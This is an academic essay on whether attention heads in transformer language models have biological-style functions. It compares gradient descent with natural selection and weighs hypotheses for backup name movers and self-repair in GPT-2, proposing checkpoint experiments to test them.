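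Training doesn't need this defence, because Cummins's argument about natural selection doesn't carry over to it. Cummins says it is a mistake to think of natural selection as negative feedback, if that means that an organism's success or failure can affect its inherited characteristics. But training is negative feedback in this sense, because it measures a network's errors and changes that network's weights in response. McClamrock allows for this in an aside, noting that in learning or training, what a structure does might affect the structure of the same individual.

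### What gradient descent responds to

It doesn't follow that training is selection. Training adjusts weights by gradient descent. If $s$ is the list of all the weights and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, each step replaces $s$ with

$$s - \eta \nabla L,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It doesn't measure how much a component contributes now, which is what an ablation tries to measure.

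A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that a head's success at copying a name is $ab$, where $a$ is how strongly it attends to the name and $b$ is how strongly its matrix copies what it attends to. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$, so that copying is perfect at $ab = 1$. One step then raises $a$ by

$$\eta\,(1 - ab)\,b.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = 0.1$, the step adds about 0.01 to $a$ if $b$ is 0.1, and about 0.05 if $b$ is 0.5. The head's attention grows almost five times as fast if its matrix already copies well. The matrix's copying is therefore part of the reason the head now attends to names, which is close to what Wright's formula requires.

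If $a$ is instead fixed at 1 and only $b$ can change, each step raises $b$ by $\eta(1 - b)$, so $b$ grows fastest when the head does no copying. The benefit that more copying *would* bring explains this growth, not any benefit that copying has already brought. The case where both $a$ and $b$ can change is more realistic, because real heads need several parts to work together. Even so, gradient descent can start building an effect that the component has never had, whereas natural selection can favor an effect only once some variant has it.

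*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that a weight configuration gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It acknowledges a "crucial disanalogy" with evolution, since mutations are random whereas training moves weights towards lower loss, but argues that this doesn't matter because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also holds that a language model's training history determines what counts as success for it. It notes that many models are trained further after learning to predict text, for example on human preferences. An attention head could therefore have formed during training for one goal and been retained during training for another.

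Unlike evolution, training a single network involves no population or reproduction. Arthur argues that cumulative selection needs neither, only a system whose features vary randomly, whose states differ in how long they last, and whose current state lasts about as long as recent ones did. Gradient descent meets these conditions because each step uses a random sample of the training data, the weights change less as they approach an optimum, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar.

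However, the gradient directs changes to the weights, so they don't vary purely at random. Arthur thinks allowing biased search does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder only chooses which animals reproduce, while the gradient produces the useful changes itself. A trait can also last without being useful. In some networks, a neuron that is off for every training text receives no gradient and may never change. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer, so the neuron's uselessness would seem to count as an adaptation.

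*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the missing variation may lie in the random weights with which training starts. Gradient descent strengthens patterns that happen to reduce the error and weakens others, so a component has something like competitors within the same network. Training also keeps altering the patterns it strengthens. Without those changes it would be a sieve, which only filters what is already there, and Arthur agrees with Neander that a sieve is not cumulative selection.

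Training by gradient descent does not meet Millikan's definition of function. An update alters an existing weight instead of selecting among competing copies, and no network ever ran with the values that the gradient counted against. Attention heads could still have functions under a theory closer to Wright's, which requires only that a component's effects on the loss explain its present form. This weaker sense seems reasonable, provided that researchers don't take "function" to imply everything it does in biology.

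A researcher would still have to show which effect shaped the head. The gradient adds up a weight's effects on every text in the sample and through every route to the output, so training can strengthen a head because of one effect and produce others as by-products. Head 10.7 is probably an example. If training shaped it for copy suppression, which helps on ordinary text, the label "negative name mover" describes a by-product. However, the evidence for that benefit comes from the finished model, so the benefit may not be what shaped the head during training.

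### Why a model would repair damage it never meets

Self-repair is a good test case because nobody removes name movers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against such damage looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that it may have helped during training, though it may not help when the model is used.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. If they were right, taking over from a missing head would be a selected effect in the sense closer to Wright's, because heads really did lose inputs from one another during training. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout. So dropout is not the general cause, though it could still increase self-repair in models trained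 with it.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break a component, causing a kind of "natural dropout". A head that could take over would then reduce the loss until the damaged component recovered. The word "backup" would be appropriate on this hypothesis too. They say the conjecture needs further research, and mention superposition as another possible explanation.

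Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis called iterative inference, which doesn't involve damage. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer makes changes that tend to improve it. Several heads can move names. The earliest one to detect that a name needs moving moves it, and probably also writes a signal that this has been done. If a researcher ablates that head, the name still needs moving, and a later head moves it.

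To look for such signals, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the input it reads. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, in proportion to how much they had added, as expected if its output signalled that its task was complete. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both effects. There is also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account of transformers. Previous token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a circuit whose layers have different jobs.

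If the iterative inference account of name moving is right, the backup heads' selected effect would be to move a name when no earlier head has done so, and ablation would be an unusual way of creating that situation. "Backup" would then accurately describe how the heads behave but not why they exist, since this account doesn't require the name movers ever to have been damaged during training.

Some self-repair is a side effect of other things the model does, such as normalisation. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after finding the effect of normalisation. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads. When the name movers are ablated, these heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less, as copy suppression predicts.

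By contrast, the backup heads attend less to a name that the model already predicts, and raise its score when they do attend to it. McDougall and colleagues intervened on the direction that represents the predicted name, but this didn't account for the whole effect, so these heads must also respond to something else. Self-repair may therefore have several causes in the same model, and training may have selected for only some of them.

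### What training checkpoints could show

Ablating a finished model can measure these mechanisms but can't establish why they are there. If two networks had exactly the same weights, every ablation would have the same result in both, because the result depends only on the weights, the text and the intervention. But if the first had been trained normally and the second had been trained while its name movers kept failing, taking over from the name movers would have been useful during training only in the second.

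Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, provide some of the missing history. The hypotheses predict different things about them.

| Hypothesis | Was taking over useful during training? | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes, whenever dropout disrupted the main heads | More self-repair than in an otherwise identical model trained without dropout |
| Accidental damage | Yes, while the damage lasted | Main heads sometimes fail, and other heads become better at taking over afterwards |
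| Iterative inference | Yes, on texts where no earlier head had done the job | Later heads already move names in ordinary text, and learn to hold back when an earlier head has done so |
| Normalisation | No | Self-repair depends on the change in the divisor and disappears when the researcher holds the divisor fixed |

Such studies are feasible. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) repeated one intervention at seven checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. A probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations) predicted the answer. When the model's output differed from the probe's prediction, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. This corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. It differs from self-repair because the researchers make the correction.

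The trend across checkpoints is also hard to interpret, because the probe may have become more accurate or the model more responsive to the push, and the overall percentages don't separate the two. Pushing towards the known right answer already had a large effect early on, so the model wasn't simply unresponsive. A study of self-repair would face the same ambiguity, so at each checkpoint it should measure separately whether the backup heads can copy names and whether they respond when the name movers are missing.

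Even a clear order of events wouldn't prove selection, because one ability can develop after another without being caused by it. Researchers could test for selection by restarting training from a checkpoint at which the backup heads don't yet take over. One copy would train as usual, while another would skip the updates from texts on which the main name movers write little. If the backup heads learned to take over just as well in the second copy, those texts weren't the reason. In a third copy, researchers could occasionally damage the name movers during training to see whether this increases self-repair.

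This would be difficult for head 9.9 and its backups, because OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data. The five models with the same architecture that He and colleagues compared are better candidates, and so are the Pythia models, whose training data and checkpoints are public. But an answer for one of these models would be only indirect evidence about why GPT-2 small has backup name movers.
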